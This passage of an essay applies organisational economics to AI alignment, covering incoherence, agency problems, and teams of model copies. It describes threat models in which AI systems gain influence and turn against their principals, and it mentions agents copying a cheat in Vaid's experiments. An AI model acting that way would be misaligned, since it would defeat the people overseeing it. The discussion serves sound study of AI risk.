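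The experiments have a more modest use for teams of copies, as a kind of noise audit. Two copies of a model may answer the same question differently, just as two underwriters may quote the same customer different prices, and this seems more likely on long tasks.

### Whether incoherence makes a system safer

Advanced AI could be dangerous even if it turned out to be incoherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* finds the survey too weak to support its conclusions and argues that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. For example, people are much less single-minded than bacteria, but they kill bacteria whenever they clean a sink.

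Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that growing capability can outweigh falling coherence. As a rough guide, a system's effectiveness is its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that uses 30 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 9 for a system with a capability of 10 that uses 90 percent coherently. Large states have the same advantage over small ones, and can do great harm even when their policies don't fit together.

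### Delegating to a smarter agent

Researchers also draw on work about organizations when debating how much harm an unfaithful AI could do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI systems may pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints about the police, until people gradually lose control of society. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, that this is an agency problem and that economists' models of such problems don't predict disaster. The agents in these models are usually perfectly rational, yet the losses they cause are typically modest.

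Hanson thinks it plausible that losses from agency problems grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do. If AI agents do twice as much for people, people might lose twice as much and still gain overall. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspects the child would be better off with cleverer ones.

In the standard agency model, such limits exist because the principal can always decline to hire anyone. A principal who understands the situation won't accept a contract that leaves them worse off than hiring no one, so the most they can lose from hidden effort is what they stood to gain by delegating.

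This limit disappears if the principal doesn't know what the agent might do. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson raised this problem in a 2020 reply to Hanson. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic, and its solution uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they rule out this kind of surprise.

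Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, despite searching extensively and talking to specialists. Most models assume that courts can enforce contracts, but they might not be able to enforce them against a very powerful AI. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results, so applying these models to a new kind of agent is risky. They thought new models might help estimate how much AI agents could gain at people's expense, but that the existing ones couldn't settle the question.

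Christiano replied that his scenario didn't require unusually large agency losses. AI systems might make ordinary gains at first and later use them to acquire more influence. An employee who buys a gun with their wages and shoots their employer does enormous harm, but an agency model of the job would not include that harm.

Hanson argues that the burden of proof is on people who think AI will be radically different from other agents. Carlier and Davidson's points about unforeseen actions and unenforceable contracts partly meet that burden, at least for an AI much more capable than the people supervising it. The experience of firms seems more relevant to an AI that people can understand, test and replace.

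### What copies of one model would share

Many organizations are incoherent because their members want different things. Copies of one model might avoid this. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that reproduces a person's brain well enough to do their job. Each copy would start with the motives of the saved original. If a fresh copy replaced it after a short task, its values would have little time to drift. Shulman predicted that such copies would form "superorganisms," groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

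Developers can restart today's language models from the same saved state, much as they could restart copies of brains. A fresh start stopped most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments, which fits Shulman's argument.

Identical values don't always prevent conflict. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the same money, each for itself. Shulman points out that someone who cared equally about all their future copies would want those copies to care equally about one another. Managers can also recreate conflict through instructions. If they tell one copy to increase sales and another to reduce complaints, the two may work against each other, as sales and service departments may.

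Private information would remain a problem even if every copy of an AI system had the same goal, as it does in Marschak's teams. Unlike people, copies start with the same background knowledge, have no careers to protect by hiding bad news, and can pass on complete records of their work. But someone still has to read those records. If 1,000 agents each write 500 words an hour, keeping up with all of them would mean reading half a million words an hour.

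In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly objects that even perfectly shared values are compatible with poor coordination. Copies of a mind that learn different jobs may also change in ways that nobody can merge back into one mind. Replacing them all with new copies of one original would keep them alike, but the best all-round copy might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

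One reason to use several copies of an AI system is that they can divide their attention. Cyert and March's managers had to take problems one at a time, but a firm of copies could add another copy whenever it had a problem to examine. Somebody would still have to weigh the problems against one another. In Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, agents with narrow jobs overlooked harms that a single agent noticed. But if an agent's errors become more scattered as its work gets longer, giving everything to one agent is risky too. A team of separate copies has to choose between these risks, though the single large mind that Yudkowsky describes might not.

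Voting should cause less trouble among copies of an AI system than among people, because copies will usually rank the options similarly. Even if their rankings varied at random, majority voting by three copies on three options would produce a cycle only about 6 percent of the time.

Voting can also make copies of an AI system more consistent. If each copy chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and the copies answer independently, two copies will agree 52 percent of the time, but two panels of 25 that decide by majority will agree about 74 percent of the time. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. If variance contributed 0.09 to the error and squared bias 0.01, averaging nine answers would reduce the total from 0.10 to 0.02, and half of what remained would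 be bias. A team of copies can thus remove much of its random disagreement, but not the mistakes that all its members share. Averaging is also impractical when the first attempt can't be undone.

Competition might act more strongly on copies than on firms. A successful firm's habits are hard for rivals to copy, as Toyota's competitors found, but a developer can copy a successful model exactly. Shulman expected intense competition to push brain emulations' wages down to the cost of running them. Superorganisms with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the rest for computers. Hanson replies that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains at lower cost. He grants that copies trained for the same job would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason to expect one group of them to take over a civilization. He observes that strong loyalty has been much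 more common in small groups than in large ones, both in nature and among human organizations.

### Teams of different models or owners

A team of different models is more like a human organization, because its members may differ in their tendencies as well as their information. In Vaid's experiments, for example, whether agents copied a cheat depended on the model. If the models rank options differently, the theorems on group choice apply to them as they do to directors. Diversity also has a benefit, since one model may avoid a mistake that another makes consistently. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would reduce this benefit.

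Agents that run the same model can still have conflicting interests if they work for different owners. Suppose a supplier and a manufacturer each use a copy of the model to negotiate the price of a part. One copy will try to raise the price and the other to lower it, and each has reason to hide what its owner would accept. They may therefore fail to agree on a price that would benefit both owners, just as two countries may fail to avoid a war. Anyone who treated the pair as one decision-maker would then see it as incoherent, even if each copy had served its owner perfectly.
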